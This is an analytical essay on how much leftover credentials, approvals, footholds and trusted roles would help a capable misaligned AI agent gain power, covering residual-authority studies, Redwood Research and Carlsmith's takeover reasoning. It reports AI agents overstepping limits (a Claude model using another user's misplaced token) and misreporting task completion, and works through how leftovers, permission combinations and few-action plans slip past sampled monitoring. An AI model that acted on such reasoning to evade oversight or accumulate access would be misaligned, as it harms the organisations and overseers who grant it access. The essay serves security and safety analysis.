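# How much leftover access would add to a capable misaligned AI agent

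## What leftover access is and how to measure what it adds

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that plans and acts over many steps to reach a goal. It runs commands, edits files, sends email and operates other software, and it needs some form of permission for nearly all of this. Leftover access is any access or other resource that earlier agents obtained and that remains usable after the task that produced it has ended. Ordinary security practice already gives reasons to remove it, but few people have written directly about how much it would help a later, more capable agent that pursued goals nobody intended. Such an agent might be able to gain access on its own whenever it needed to, which would make old access worth little to it. Old access also expires, or someone cancels it.

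In an ordinary case, a company asks an agent to copy sales records from one database to another and gives it a key. The key is a credential, the general term for a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of the right to enter. The agent finishes within the hour. Someone should then revoke the key, which means cancelling it, but the job is done and the key causes no problems, so it stays in a settings file. Months later, a different agent working on an unrelated job on the same machine finds it.

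Anthropic reports a similar case in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). A user asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but the model had no login there. Without asking for one, it searched an internal system, found a misplaced access token, and used it, aware that it belonged to a different user. The case falls outside the definition above because the token was a person's and no agent had left it behind, but a later agent could find an uncancelled key the same way.

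### How leftovers build up without a plan

Leftover access can build up without anyone intending it, even when each agent just finishes its task and stops. If one short task in a hundred left a working credential behind, ten thousand tasks would leave about a hundred, minus any that expire or are removed.

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks using, and trying to break, a group of agents that had email accounts, file storage and the power to run system commands. Routine short requests left background processes running with no end condition. The agents showed little sign of scheming. They had scheduling tools that would have let them pursue a goal on their own for days, but they rarely used them and asked their owners for instructions instead. In several cases an agent also reported that a task was complete when the state of the machine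 contradicted the report, so an agent's claim to have cleaned up is fairly weak evidence that it has. The study was exploratory and the software was buggy, so we can't use it to estimate how often leftovers arise in normal use.

When a coding agent asks its user for permission to run a command, many products save the answer as a rule for next time. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the permission that remains after the original task "residual authority" and measures how fast it grows. The paper takes later actions that would have needed approval from a fresh start and counts the share that now go through silently. In the coding agent Goose, which stores approvals by tool name, all of them did after one harmless task. In Google's Gemini CLI, the share was 12% after one task, 44% after two and 84% after 64. OpenAI's Codex and another agent, OpenCode, compare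 new commands with old approvals more closely, and after 64 tasks their shares were only 12% and 11%. How quickly residual authority grows therefore depends largely on how the product is designed.

Agent systems are worse at removing access than at granting it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) rates revocation for agents as harder than closing a departing employee's accounts. One reason is that many events should trigger it, including the end of a task, a cancelled workflow, a removed tool, a changed model and a leaked credential. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that carry information from one session to the next, and only 72 dealt with authority at all. The survey found mechanisms for granting and checking permission but almost none for withdrawing it as circumstances change or letting it expire.

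The gap does not look technically necessary. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses the title phrase for a temporary permission that stays open after the piece of work that justified it has ended. He built a monitor that closes such permissions automatically and compared it with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. On the tasks that tested closure, both versions completed the work equally well, so leaving the permissions open contributed nothing to it. The monitor blocked all ten attempts to reuse a permission after its work had ended, while the other version allowed all ten. Ten attempts is a small test, and the monitor works only if every action passes through it and someone has written down in advance what the task requires.

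Cleanup here means how completely and quickly an organisation finds and removes access it no longer needs. Much of the argument depends on how good cleanup is.

### The kinds of leftover

Credentials are the most obvious kind of leftover access. Ding and colleagues describe the typical failure, in which a stored credential still grants access long after the user meant it to lapse. Another kind is the standing approval, a saved permission that lets an agent act without asking again. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse, with access to sensitive systems granted only when needed and only for the length of the task.

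An account is an identity that a system recognises over time. Agents on long jobs need their own accounts because access that ends with a user's session doesn't last long enough. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of an agent that sets up a new employee over days or weeks, ordering hardware from one department and enrolling the person in benefits with another. Such an account is a high-value target because whoever takes it over can act across several of the company's systems for a long time.

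A foothold is a lasting presence inside a system, such as an account or a running program, that allows further action. The background processes in the *Agents of Chaos* experiment could serve as footholds if a later agent found a way to direct them. Tomašev and colleagues also list a deliberate form, in which an agent completes its task properly but hides a weakness in the finished product that the agent or a third party can exploit later.

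*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that cancelling access cannot recall information that has already reached a recipient. If a copied customer list includes passwords, those work until someone changes them. Likewise, if an agent's notes record an unpatched flaw in a server, the notes stay useful until someone repairs the server, even if the company cancels every key.

Money and computing capacity, such as a balance in a payment account or a rented server that nobody has switched off, provide access only indirectly. An agent can use them for many things, including more attempts to gain new access. A trusted role is a position in which people or systems check an agent's work less than they would check a newcomer's. Under the scheme of Tomašev and colleagues, agents with a good reputation would operate with minimal intervention, and reputation would itself become an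 asset. A later agent that took over such a role under the same name would also get the light supervision, unless someone started a new record.

### The later agent

A misaligned agent pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Anthropic distinguishes agentic misalignment, in which a model acts on its own motivation against a user's instructions, from harmful compliance, in which the model obeys a harmful request (Alignment Science Blog, 2026). A criminal who directs an obedient agent to an old password poses a real danger, but this is harmful compliance rather than misalignment.

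Misalignment alone would not make an agent good at exploiting leftovers. It also has to be coherent: a single agent, or a set of cooperating copies, that holds one goal over time and carries out plans towards it. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) puts the distinction in statistical terms by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

An agent's errors are bias when they go in the same direction each time, and variance when they differ from one time to the next. An agent whose errors are mostly bias consistently pursues the wrong objective. If they are mostly variance, its failures are more like industrial accidents, and it would have no particular reason to go back for a key it saw last week. The paper examines a theory that behaviour becomes less coherent as intelligence rises, and in its synthetic test variance came to dominate as models grew. If that pattern held for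 real agents, high capability and steady bad intent would occur together less often than people usually assume.

A coherent misaligned agent would probably value access whatever its goal was. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes power-seeking as a tendency to preserve options and acquire resources that help with almost any objective. It cites a hide-and-seek experiment in which agents earned points only for hiding or finding one another, yet the hiders learned to seize movable blocks and lock them in place.

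Agents can gather access without having such a goal. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during security exercises. In one, credentials and further infrastructure at a security company became accessible. In another, a research model got into a company's application, recognised that the cloud account it had entered was unrelated to the exercise, and stopped. Axios interprets these incidents, and a similar one at OpenAI, as models trying to finish their assigned test rather than pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic's review of several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Claude Opus 4.6 also found no sign of unexpected coherent goals, though the model's behaviour was still changing during training and the review relied on another model's summaries.

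Leftover access is still unsafe, because a credential works for whoever presents it. The later agent may be a newer model from another company, and it can still use a credential that an earlier agent left in a settings file with no bad intent. But the earlier agents were only trying to finish their tasks, so they didn't choose access for its value to a future plan or record where they left it. The later agent will have no use for much of this access, or will never find it.

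### Marginal uplift

Marginal uplift measures how much leftover access helps a later agent, which a count of the leftovers does not. It is the agent's chance of success with the leftovers minus its chance without them. Without leftovers, the agent has to rely on fresh access, which it obtains by its own effort when it needs it, so its chance of success is the chance that fresh access is enough.

We have to define success before we can put a number on either chance. Success could be as small as reading one mailbox by Friday, or as large as what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Large aims involve plans with several steps, for which the calculation gives different results, so it is best to begin with an agent that needs to enter one system once.

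Let F be the chance that fresh access works and L the chance that leftover access works, and suppose for now that the two are independent. Without leftovers the agent succeeds with probability F. With them it fails only if both routes fail, which has probability (1 − L)(1 − F), so its chance of success is

1 − (1 − L)(1 − F) = F + L(1 − F).

Subtracting F leaves the uplift:

U = L(1 − F).

Leftovers add something only when fresh access would have failed. Suppose L is 0.3. If F is 0.2, the agent's chance rises from 0.2 to 0.44, so U is 0.24. If F is 0.9, its chance rises from 0.9 to 0.93, so U is 0.03. The same leftovers add one-eighth as much in the second case. With F at 0.9, even leftovers that always worked would add only 0.1.

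The experiments of Zhang and colleagues come close to measuring U. They ran the same attacks on agents twice, once from a fresh start and once with approvals saved from earlier harmless tasks. In the controlled test of 508 cases, saved approvals raised the success rate from zero to as much as 35.1%, depending on the model. In a live test of 55 cases on three working coding agents, the average gain was 24.9 percentage points. The controlled test counted an attack as a success only if the harmful action went through without a new approval, which was impossible from a fresh start. F was therefore zero by design and the gain equaled L. The gain would have been smaller for an agent that had another way to take the harmful action. The attacks also came from outsiders who planted instructions in what the agents read, not from misaligned agents. Claude Sonnet 5 hardly ever attempted the harmful action,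 and saved approvals did not raise its success rate.

Most of this literature is in that position. Zhang and colleagues, Santos-Grueiro, and Ding and colleagues show that permissions outlast their tasks, a premise of the view that leftover access matters. They study the security of present agents and do not estimate F for a much more capable one.

F depends on the agent's skill and on entry security (how hard it is to gain new access to a system). L depends on a chain of conditions. The old access must still work (credentials differ greatly in how long they last), the agent must find it, it must lead somewhere useful, and the agent must be able to use it before anyone notices and shuts it off. The formula is slightly inaccurate for leftover money, because an agent that spends it on more attempts also raises F.

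The assumption of independence is more doubtful. A company that is careless about cancelling keys may well be careless about entry security too. Suppose half of all targets are lax, with L at 0.5 and F at 0.9, and half are strict, with both at 0.1. L then averages 0.3 and F averages 0.5, so the formula gives an uplift of 0.15. Calculating each half separately gives 0.05 for the lax targets and 0.09 for the strict ones, an average of 0.07. The uplift is smaller because leftover access is most common where the agent least needs it. Companies with strong entry security and poor cleanup would raise the figure instead. A more capable agent is better at breaking in and probably also better at finding and using old keys, which complicates the estimate further. The dispute over leftover access is therefore about how large L and F are and whether they move together.

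## The case that leftover access matters

Anyone arguing that leftover access matters has to show that F, the chance that fresh access is enough, stays well below one even for a capable agent, or that L stays high where F is low. Nobody seems to have made that case in full, but researchers have supplied most of the parts, usually while working on other problems. Together the parts form four independent arguments. The conduct of a group of state-sponsored intruders is then a test of whether skilled attackers value old access in practice.

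### Gaining access takes time and risks exposure

An agent that tries to enter a system may set off an alarm. If nobody could stop the agent, the alarm would do it little harm. Any weaker agent has to take alarms seriously, because its developers can shut it down, retrain it or cut it off from the network.

Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of getting in and a 5% chance of getting the agent caught and shut down. Otherwise nothing happens and the agent tries again. Writing s for the first chance and d for the second, its chance of getting in before anyone catches it is

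F = s / (s + d) = 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8.

More time can't raise F above that ceiling, but a deadline can lower F. An agent with time for only three attempts has a chance of about 0.46.

Leftover access can add more when a plan needs several systems, because the risk of capture compounds. Suppose an agent must enter five systems, with a one-in-five risk of capture at each, and loses everything if caught once. It succeeds with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If leftover access already opens three of the five, the agent has two left to enter and its chance rises to 0.64. The uplift is about 0.31, compared with at most 0.2 for a single system. This estimate is generous because it assumes that all three pieces of leftover access still work and that using them alerts nobody. If using each one carried the same risk of capture as a fresh entry, leftover access would add nothing, so the uplift depends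 heavily on whether defenders notice its use.

The idea that a misaligned AI might hold back for fear of exposure comes from *Making deals with early schemers*, a post by Redwood Research, which works on keeping control of AI systems that may be misaligned. The post is about compensating such systems for cooperating and doesn't discuss leftover access. It focuses on "early" misaligned AIs, which it defines as those with at most about a 1% chance of ending up with significant control of the future. Such an AI is unlikely to take over by itself and should expect a more capable model to replace it.

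The post includes a fictional scenario set in 2028, in which a misaligned model finds several security flaws in its own data centre. It uses none of them, because nothing it could do afterwards looks promising enough to justify the risk of getting caught. An old credential that gave the same access with less risk of detection might change that decision. It might also change nothing, because the model would still lack a good plan for what to do once inside. The scenario is invented, so it illustrates the reasoning but isn't evidence for it.

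Redwood Research also lists things an early AI could do to help its successors, such as running unmonitored copies of itself inside the company or writing insecure software for a later AI to exploit. These would be deliberate leftovers, and Redwood gives reasons to expect an early AI to gain little from them. Helping a successor benefits the early AI only if the successor happens to share its goals, chooses to reward it, or came out of training with goals that the early AI had shaped. Redwood is unsure about the first possibility and sceptical about the other two. Developers could also vary the training data between models to make shared goals less likely. These reasons apply only to deliberate preparation, because a forgotten key helps a successor whatever its goals.

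This argument applies only to agents up to a certain level of capability. Redwood Research guesses that a misaligned AI's prospects improve drastically once AI can do all of the work of AI research and development, partly because people lose oversight at that stage. After that, fear of exposure would restrain an agent much less.

### Positions that an agent cannot regain on demand

Fresh access depends on entry security on the day the agent needs it, while leftover access depends on entry security on the day an earlier agent got it and on any cleanup since. Tightening entry security can therefore make fresh access harder to get without removing leftover access. Suppose F is 0.9 and L is 0.3, so the uplift is 0.03. If the organisation then makes entry much harder but leaves the old access in place, F might fall to 0.3 while L stays at 0.3. The uplift would rise to 0.21, even though the organisation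 would be safer overall.

A serious security overhaul usually includes cancelling old keys, but it could miss the ones that belong to agents. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a taxonomy of the ways organisations lose control of machine accounts, describes how companies check who still needs access by asking managers and employees to vouch for each grant. That procedure doesn't work for AI agents, so their access goes unreviewed. The taxonomy also includes the "orphaned AI identity", an agent's account that stays active after its project has ended.

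Access that has already been used up can come back too. Ding and colleagues describe how this can happen when engineers restore an agent from a saved state. The restored agent words its request slightly differently, the outside system treats it as new, and the agent uses a single-use approval twice.

Trusted roles are hard to regain for a different reason. Under the scheme of Tomašev and colleagues, an agent could receive standing permissions because it belongs to an organisation, holds a current safety certification, or has a reputation score above some threshold. A reputation score reflects a track record, which a newly arrived agent doesn't have, however intelligent it is. It could impersonate an agent that has one, but it would then be relying on a position that another agent had built up. If an agent's score drops suddenly or a monitor flags its behaviour, the system also immediately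 cancels active tokens throughout the chain of agents to which it has passed work, so an agent risks losing a trusted role each time it misuses it.

An agent can always try to get more money and computing capacity, but its competitors are getting more as well. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption gives a reason to think that starting shares tend to last. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a matching strategy that would win them about as much influence. Under this assumption, if unaligned AI starts with 1% of the world's resources and humans have the other 99%, humans can expect to end up with about 99% of the influence, a conclusion Christiano takes from an argument by Jessica Taylor.

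Christiano was thinking about what alignment research has to achieve, not about leftover access, and he regards the assumption as a good approximation that isn't strictly true. It only modestly supports the case that leftovers matter, because a few idle servers and a forgotten payment balance are a minute share of the world's resources, and under the assumption a minute share stays minute. He worries most that the assumption could fail because people can build smart AI but can't align it, which would give the AI strategies they can't copy. A misaligned agent in that position could outgrow its starting share, so the share would matter less. The assumption is most useful for a contest among several AI systems of similar ability, where one starts with more than the others.

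A leftover is more valuable to an agent the harder it would be to replace. Defenders also need to know whether anyone can take it back. The entries in this table are judgements based on how each kind of leftover works.

| Leftover | How hard it is to replace | Whether anyone can revoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Easy where entry security is weak, hard if the organisation has tightened it since | Yes, once someone knows it exists |
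| Standing approval | Easy if users approve requests without much thought | Yes, by deleting the saved rule |
| Account | Moderate, and harder if the account's long history is what makes people accept it | Yes, though an orphaned account has no owner to close it |
| Foothold | As hard as entering the system again | Yes, but someone has to find it first |
| Hidden weakness in finished software | Hard, because it takes another chance to work on the same software | Only by finding and repairing it |
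| Money | Easy in small amounts, slow in large ones | A bank can freeze a balance but can't undo what the money has already bought |
| Computing capacity | Easy in small amounts, hard at the scale needed to run many copies of a large model | Yes, the provider can switch it off |
| Trusted role | Hard, because a track record takes time | Yes, and quickly, if anyone sees a reason to |
| Knowledge | Varies from a password to years of observing how an organisation works | No, though changing the thing it describes can make it useless |

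Credentials, which most people think of first, are easier to replace than trusted roles and inside knowledge. For example, if an old agent's notes name the managers who approve invoices without reading them, the company can only make the notes useless by changing how those managers work.

### Small pieces that combine

Suppose one leftover permission lets an agent request access to a payroll system, and another lets it approve such requests. An agent with both could approve its own request and get into the system, even though neither permission grants access by itself. Someone reviewing the permissions one at a time could reasonably leave both in place.

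*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) explains why the usual safeguard can miss dangerous combinations of permissions. Since the 1970s, security engineers have followed the principle of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the permissions its job requires. Reviews based on this principle check permissions one at a time. But an agent can read the output of one system, write to another, start a workflow and hand work to a second agent, and the sequence may be dangerous even if each step is harmless. The paper identifies two features of agents that make this worse. First, an agent that can't open sensitive data may still have the authority to approve someone else's access to it, which the paper calls gatekeeping. Second, an agent can act through other agents that it influences.

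*Who Governs the Machine?* calls the same problem cross-system privilege accumulation, where individually authorised grants add up to access that nobody approved. It gives a critical rating to the related risk that an agent will combine data from several systems in a way that none of the individual grants was meant to allow.

If an agent can combine pieces of leftover access, their value can grow faster than their number. Ten pieces make 45 possible pairs and a hundred make 4,950. If one pair in a thousand were useful, ten pieces would probably contain no useful pair, while a hundred would contain about five. That rate is only illustrative, and most real pairs would be worthless because leftover access is scattered across unrelated organisations.

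The same arithmetic helps defenders. Removing half of the hundred leftovers leaves 1,225 pairs, about a quarter of the original. Expiry also disables a larger share of pairs than of single items. If each leftover has a 30% chance of still working, the chance that both items in a given pair still work is only 9%, assuming they expire independently. A combination is also useful only if one agent finds both pieces and can use them together.

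Leftovers can also combine with fresh access, which the formula U = L(1 − F) leaves out. An agent might break into one system and need a leftover approval, saved somewhere else, to go any further. Neither the approval nor the break-in would have achieved anything alone, so counting only what leftovers can do unaided would give the approval no value.

*Who Governs the Machine?* and *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* both describe agents in ordinary use. They supply the premise that permissions combine, and the idea that a later misaligned agent might combine them extends that premise. Defenders also have little research to help them trace combinations after the fact. Ding and colleagues found almost no work on recording which credential made which action possible.

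### Goals that change during deployment

In the arguments so far, one agent leaves access behind and a later one has to find it and have a use for it. Much of that difficulty disappears if the same agent gathers the access and later becomes misaligned.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how this might happen. A fitness-seeking AI has misaligned motives that centre on performing well in training and evaluations, such as wanting a high reward on its current task. In some ways it is safer than an AI with a single long-term plan, because different copies want different things and one copy would report another for a reward. Most such AIs also wouldn't care what happens years from now, so they would have little reason to store up access.

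The post argues that these motives may not last. A copy could pick up an ambitious long-term goal by chance, or because someone gave it an enormous task that seemed to permit large effects on the world. It could hide a mistake and then have to hide the cover-up, with more to lose from discovery each time. It might also discover that nobody is giving rewards during deployment, and start to reflect on what it wants instead. One copy with such a goal would be enough, because it could pass the goal to others through memory files, chat channels and shared code. Redwood Research expects ambitious goals to spread more easily this way, because recruits help with almost any long-term goal but are of little use to an AI that wants a reward for its current task.

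The author describes his whole analysis as speculative. He thinks this is currently the most plausible way for AI used inside a company to directly cause a catastrophic loss of control, though he counts it among implausible options. Some experimental evidence supports the spread of goals. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) prompted agents to hold misaligned goals they couldn't yet act on. Aligned agents that ran later carried out those goals in 58% of runs when the prompt had stated the goal, and in 18% when it had described only values.

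Redwood Research doesn't draw a conclusion about leftover access, but one follows fairly directly. An agent whose goals change still has everything it had before. It doesn't need to break into the systems it already works in, and its notes may tell it where its access leads. Some of that access is for its current task, and no cleanup policy would have removed it. The rest is left over from finished tasks. If the organisation cancels permissions at the end of every task, the agent has only its current task's access when its goals change, whereas otherwise it may also have access left over from hundreds of earlier tasks.

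F might also be high for such an agent, which would weaken the argument. People who haven't noticed the change still trust the agent, so it can ask for new permissions, and they will probably agree to requests that fit its usual work. Leftovers would add most where a request would look strange, such as when an agent that writes marketing copy asks to see the company's backups. Redwood Research proposes a test that could be adapted to measure this. Testers acting as the misaligned AI would control only a small fraction of an AI's actions and try to cause a safety failure somewhere else. Running the test with and without the remains of earlier tasks would give an estimate of U.

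### A test: how state-sponsored intruders treat old access

Some skilled human intruders keep their access for years, which they wouldn't bother to do if the ability to break in made old access nearly worthless. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, describes one such group in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory it issued with the National Security Agency, the FBI and partners abroad. The group, known as Volt Typhoon, works for the Chinese state and entered the networks of several American organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water.

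In some of these networks, the group had kept its access for at least five years. After getting legitimate accounts, it did little except learn about the network, and its choice of targets didn't fit ordinary spying. The American agencies concluded with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt physical equipment such as water and energy controls, and they feared it would do so in a crisis or war. The group kept its old access even though it could probably have broken in again, since CISA considers it skilled at finding flaws that nobody else knows about.

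The behaviour makes sense if fresh access is least reliable when it matters most. In a crisis, defenders would be watching closely, and the intruders would have little time and want to reach many organisations at once. The risks of separate break-ins would then multiply, as in the example with five systems.

Volt Typhoon maintains its footholds, while nobody looks after most leftover access. CISA describes the group returning to the same organisations over several years to check that its access still worked and to improve it. In one case it collected a victim's credentials twice in nine months to keep them current. When an AI agent finishes a task and stops, nobody does this for the access it leaves behind. Volt Typhoon is therefore good evidence that maintained access is valuable to a skilled intruder, but weaker evidence about abandoned access. The group's effort on upkeep suggests that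 abandoned access would have decayed. The advisory also describes footholds that lasted long enough to become notable, so we can't learn from it how many similar ones defenders removed in the first week.

There is a further reason to doubt the comparison. A state prepares because it has to act on a date it doesn't choose. A war may start with a few days' warning, and if breaking in takes months, the state must do it beforehand. A misaligned agent might be able to pick its own date and wait until it was ready. It may also be much faster. Holding access in advance saves time only when

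time needed for fresh access > warning time.

A team that needs six months to enter a well-defended network has to start long before a crisis, but an agent that could do the same work in an afternoon would need to start only a few hours before.

But the agent may not control how much time it has either, because its developer can replace it, retrain it or take away its network connection. Redwood Research expects an early misaligned AI to face this kind of replacement. Speed also reduces lead time more than it reduces the risk of detection. Ten break-ins in one afternoon can trigger as many alarms as ten spread over a year, and defenders may find it easier to tell that they're related.

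## The case that a capable agent would not need it

An agent far more capable than Volt Typhoon might enter ten networks without setting off an alarm, or an alarm might no longer be able to stop it. F, its chance of succeeding with fresh access alone, would then be close to one, and leftover access could add almost nothing. The substitution reply to the case for leftover access is that exploiting scattered leftovers takes much the same skill as gaining fresh access, so the agents able to use leftovers don't need them. The decay reply, which is about L, is that leftovers expire, or that someone revokes them or uses them up, before a coherent misaligned agent arrives.

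Nobody seems to have published either reply as an argument about leftover access. Writers on AI takeover supply the premises of the substitution reply, mostly without considering leftover access, and the decay reply comes from ordinary security reasoning.

### The substitution reply

If earlier agents left fifty working credentials across a dozen companies, a later agent would have to search unfamiliar systems to use them, work out what each credential opens, guess which ones defenders are watching, and fit the useful ones into a plan. According to the substitution reply, an agent that can do all this can also find an unpatched server or talk an employee into granting access. L would then be high only where F is also high.

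The reply is easier to judge with numbers. Let c be the agent's skill on a scale from 0 to 1, and let F and L both equal c, so that the two skills are identical. The formula for uplift becomes

U = c(1 − c).

Leftovers add most to an agent of middling ability. The uplift peaks at 0.25 when c is 0.5, because such an agent fails often enough to need a second route and is good enough to use one. The uplift is only about 0.01 when c is 0.99, and 0.09 when c is 0.1. So even if the skills are identical, the reply shows only that leftovers add little to very weak and very strong agents. The peak would be lower if many leftovers no longer worked. If three in ten still did, L would be 0.3c and the uplift could not exceed 0.075.

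### Takeover by many routes

Confidence in the substitution reply comes largely from the picture of AI takeover in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Together they could replace nearly every kind of leftover. Hacking would provide new credentials, footholds and computing capacity, social manipulation could win people's trust, and economic productivity would earn money. An AI could also use one ability to gain others. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* points out that an AI could raise funds through hacking or economic skill, and with enough funds it would need only ordinary human social skills to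 get AI researchers to help it.

Bostrom's scenario begins with researchers building a "seed" AI that gets steadily better at improving itself. The AI then takes over most of that work and develops whatever superpowers it lacked. It prepares in secret only after that, escaping human control if it has to, and finally acts in the open. Leftover access has no role in this sequence because the AI is already superhuman at entering outside systems by the time it tries to enter them. If the AI instead needed extra computing capacity before it could improve itself, it would need access while it was still fairly weak, and a forgotten server might help.

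The number of routes available to an agent matters as much as its skill. If an agent has twenty independent routes, each with a 30% chance of working, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or about 0.999. Leftover access that adds another route of the same quality raises that probability by about 0.0002. For an agent with only two such routes, the probability is 0.51, and the same access adds about 0.15. These figures assume that a failed attempt has no consequences for the agent.

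The picture doesn't strictly require superintelligence, because a very large number of human-level AIs might be enough. Training a model takes far more computation than running it. If training took 10³⁰ basic operations and running one copy took 10¹⁴ a second, the same computation could run more than 300 million copies for a year. If the copies cooperated, they could earn money, rent servers, recruit human helpers and search for security flaws in bulk. A few hundred old keys would add little to that. Many of the copies would also have live access for their daily work, which would probably be more useful to them than access left over from finished jobs.

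### What the picture assumes

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recast the classic argument for expecting AI takeover to make its assumptions easier to see. He thinks the argument relies very heavily on the premise that some AIs will be able to take over the world very easily and in many different ways.

The argument depends heavily on this premise. An AI that is almost certain to succeed has little reason to worry about failure. If it also has many routes, it can probably find one that avoids anything it is reluctant to do, so even a strong aversion to lying won't stop it if it can take over without lying. It then needs only some reason to prefer having taken over, and almost any goal provides one. Carlsmith cites Bostrom's example of an AI tasked with making a single paperclip that takes over the world to be extra sure it has succeeded.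 The example works only if takeover has almost no risk or other downside, because extra certainty about one paperclip is worth so little that even a 1% risk of losing the paperclip in a failed attempt would outweigh it.

In a later essay, Carlsmith separates "easy" power-seeking, which is very likely to succeed, from "many-path" power-seeking, which can proceed in many ways. He expects the two to go together in practice. Leftover access can affect either one, since an old credential may improve the agent's odds on an existing route or open a new one.

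Carlsmith leaves the premise open. If AI capabilities rise extremely fast, he finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive strategic advantage. But he also points out that somewhat weaker AIs would already have changed the world by then, partly by improving cybersecurity and monitoring at the company that built the agent, and that rival companies' AIs would be growing stronger too. The same caution applies to Bostrom's list, because *Superintelligence 8* counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI could be better than every human hacker and still fall short of that if the defenders' AIs were nearly as good. Its F might then be well below one, and the substitution reply would be much weaker.

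### When success is uncertain and routes are few

Without the premise of easy takeover, the AI has a real decision to make. Carlsmith compares its best plan for going rogue, which means seeking power in ways nobody intended, with its best alternative. Its choice depends on the chance of success and on four attitudes:

- ambition, or how much it values what success would bring
- inhibition, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way
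- failure aversion, or how much it dislikes trying and failing
- non-rogue satisfaction, or how good the alternative is by its own standards

His example is an employee considering hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has about a 50% chance of getting away with it, and she would have to lie and steal to do it. If she succeeds, she will have $10 million but live on the run. If she fails, the police may catch her.

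Some invented values show how a leftover could change her mind. Say that her present life is worth 40 to her, success is worth 100 after she allows for the lying and the life on the run, and failure is worth −50. At even odds the theft is worth 25, so she keeps her job. More generally, let p be her chance of success, V the value of success, C the cost of failure and N the value of not trying. She tries when

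pV − (1 − p)C > N, which is the same as p > (N + C) / (V + C).

Her threshold is 90/150, or 0.6. She then finds a former colleague's password that still works, which raises her chance of success from 0.5 to 0.65. The theft is now worth 47.5, so she goes ahead.

The password raised her chance of success, if she tried, by 15 percentage points. But without it she wouldn't have tried, so her chance of ending up with the money rose from zero to 0.65. The marginal uplift is the full 0.65. The formula U = L(1 − F) doesn't capture this because it applies only when the agent would make the attempt either way. When success is uncertain, a small addition to an agent's options can matter far more than the formula predicts.

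Few agents will be this close to the threshold. In this example, a 15-point improvement changes the decision only for agents whose chance was already between 45% and 60%. An agent with a 10% chance would still hold back, and one with a 90% chance would have gone ahead anyway.

A better alternative also raises the threshold. If the employee had a better career ahead of her and N rose to 80, her threshold would be 0.87 and she would no longer be tempted to use the password. Commenting on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Matthew Barnett argued that violent takeover has drawbacks that an AI could avoid by gaining power lawfully and peacefully, even if it didn't share human values. Another reader answered that those drawbacks and risks are already covered by the premise that takeover is easy. That seems right, so their disagreement is mostly about how powerful the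 AI will be.

Leftover access can also give an agent a path that its inhibitions don't block. Carlsmith suggests that if developers had good control over an AI's inhibitions, aversions to lying, manipulation and hacking might block most paths to takeover. This is easier when there are few paths. A leftover credential could reopen a blocked path, because an agent that refuses to break into a system may not regard using a credential it already has as breaking in. The Claude model that used another person's misplaced GitHub token did something similar on a small scale, since it got in without defeating any security.

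Carlsmith also says that power-seeking makes sense only if an AI cares about outcomes far enough ahead to acquire the power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes left to finish a coding task might not have time to hack into extra computing capacity, even if it would help. A server that an earlier agent left running could be available in seconds. Agents whose goals are too short-term to justify a break-in might therefore still use leftover access, though their goals would usually be small as well.

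In another essay of the same series, Carlsmith argues that restricting an AI's options can change its incentives by making success harder, even if some routes stay open. By the same reasoning, leftover access makes misbehaviour more attractive even if it doesn't guarantee success. Carlsmith also notes that checking only a sample of an AI's actions works poorly against plans that take few actions. If a company checks one action in ten and recognises every bad one it checks, a plan with twenty bad actions has a 12% chance of escaping notice. An old credential that cuts the plan to two bad actions raises that chance to 81%.

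### Whether using access and gaining it take the same skill

A capable agent plausibly would not need the leftover access that is hardest to use. An agent that can combine pieces of access from several organisations into a working plan can probably break into at least one of them directly. But a key in a settings file takes almost no skill to use, and agents use such keys all day in their ordinary work. The saved approvals that Zhang and colleagues tested were even easier to use, because the agent only had to act.

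AI abilities are uneven, too. Carlsmith expects the capabilities of roughly human-level AIs to be lopsided, and *Superintelligence 8* reports Bostrom's view that AI agents might have very different skill profiles. One agent could be excellent at searching old files but mediocre at finding security flaws. Leftover access would add very little to an agent with the opposite strengths, which would be very good at breaking into systems but bad at working out how a company's neglected ones fit together.

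Developers might create the first kind of agent on purpose. Carlsmith discusses techniques for removing particular knowledge or capabilities from a model, and hacking skill would be an obvious candidate. But developers would have to leave the agent able to use credentials, because most office work requires them. The agent would then have a low F and a fairly normal L, the combination where leftover access adds most. The same would be true of an agent trained to refuse to hack, as long as it didn't also refuse to use old credentials.

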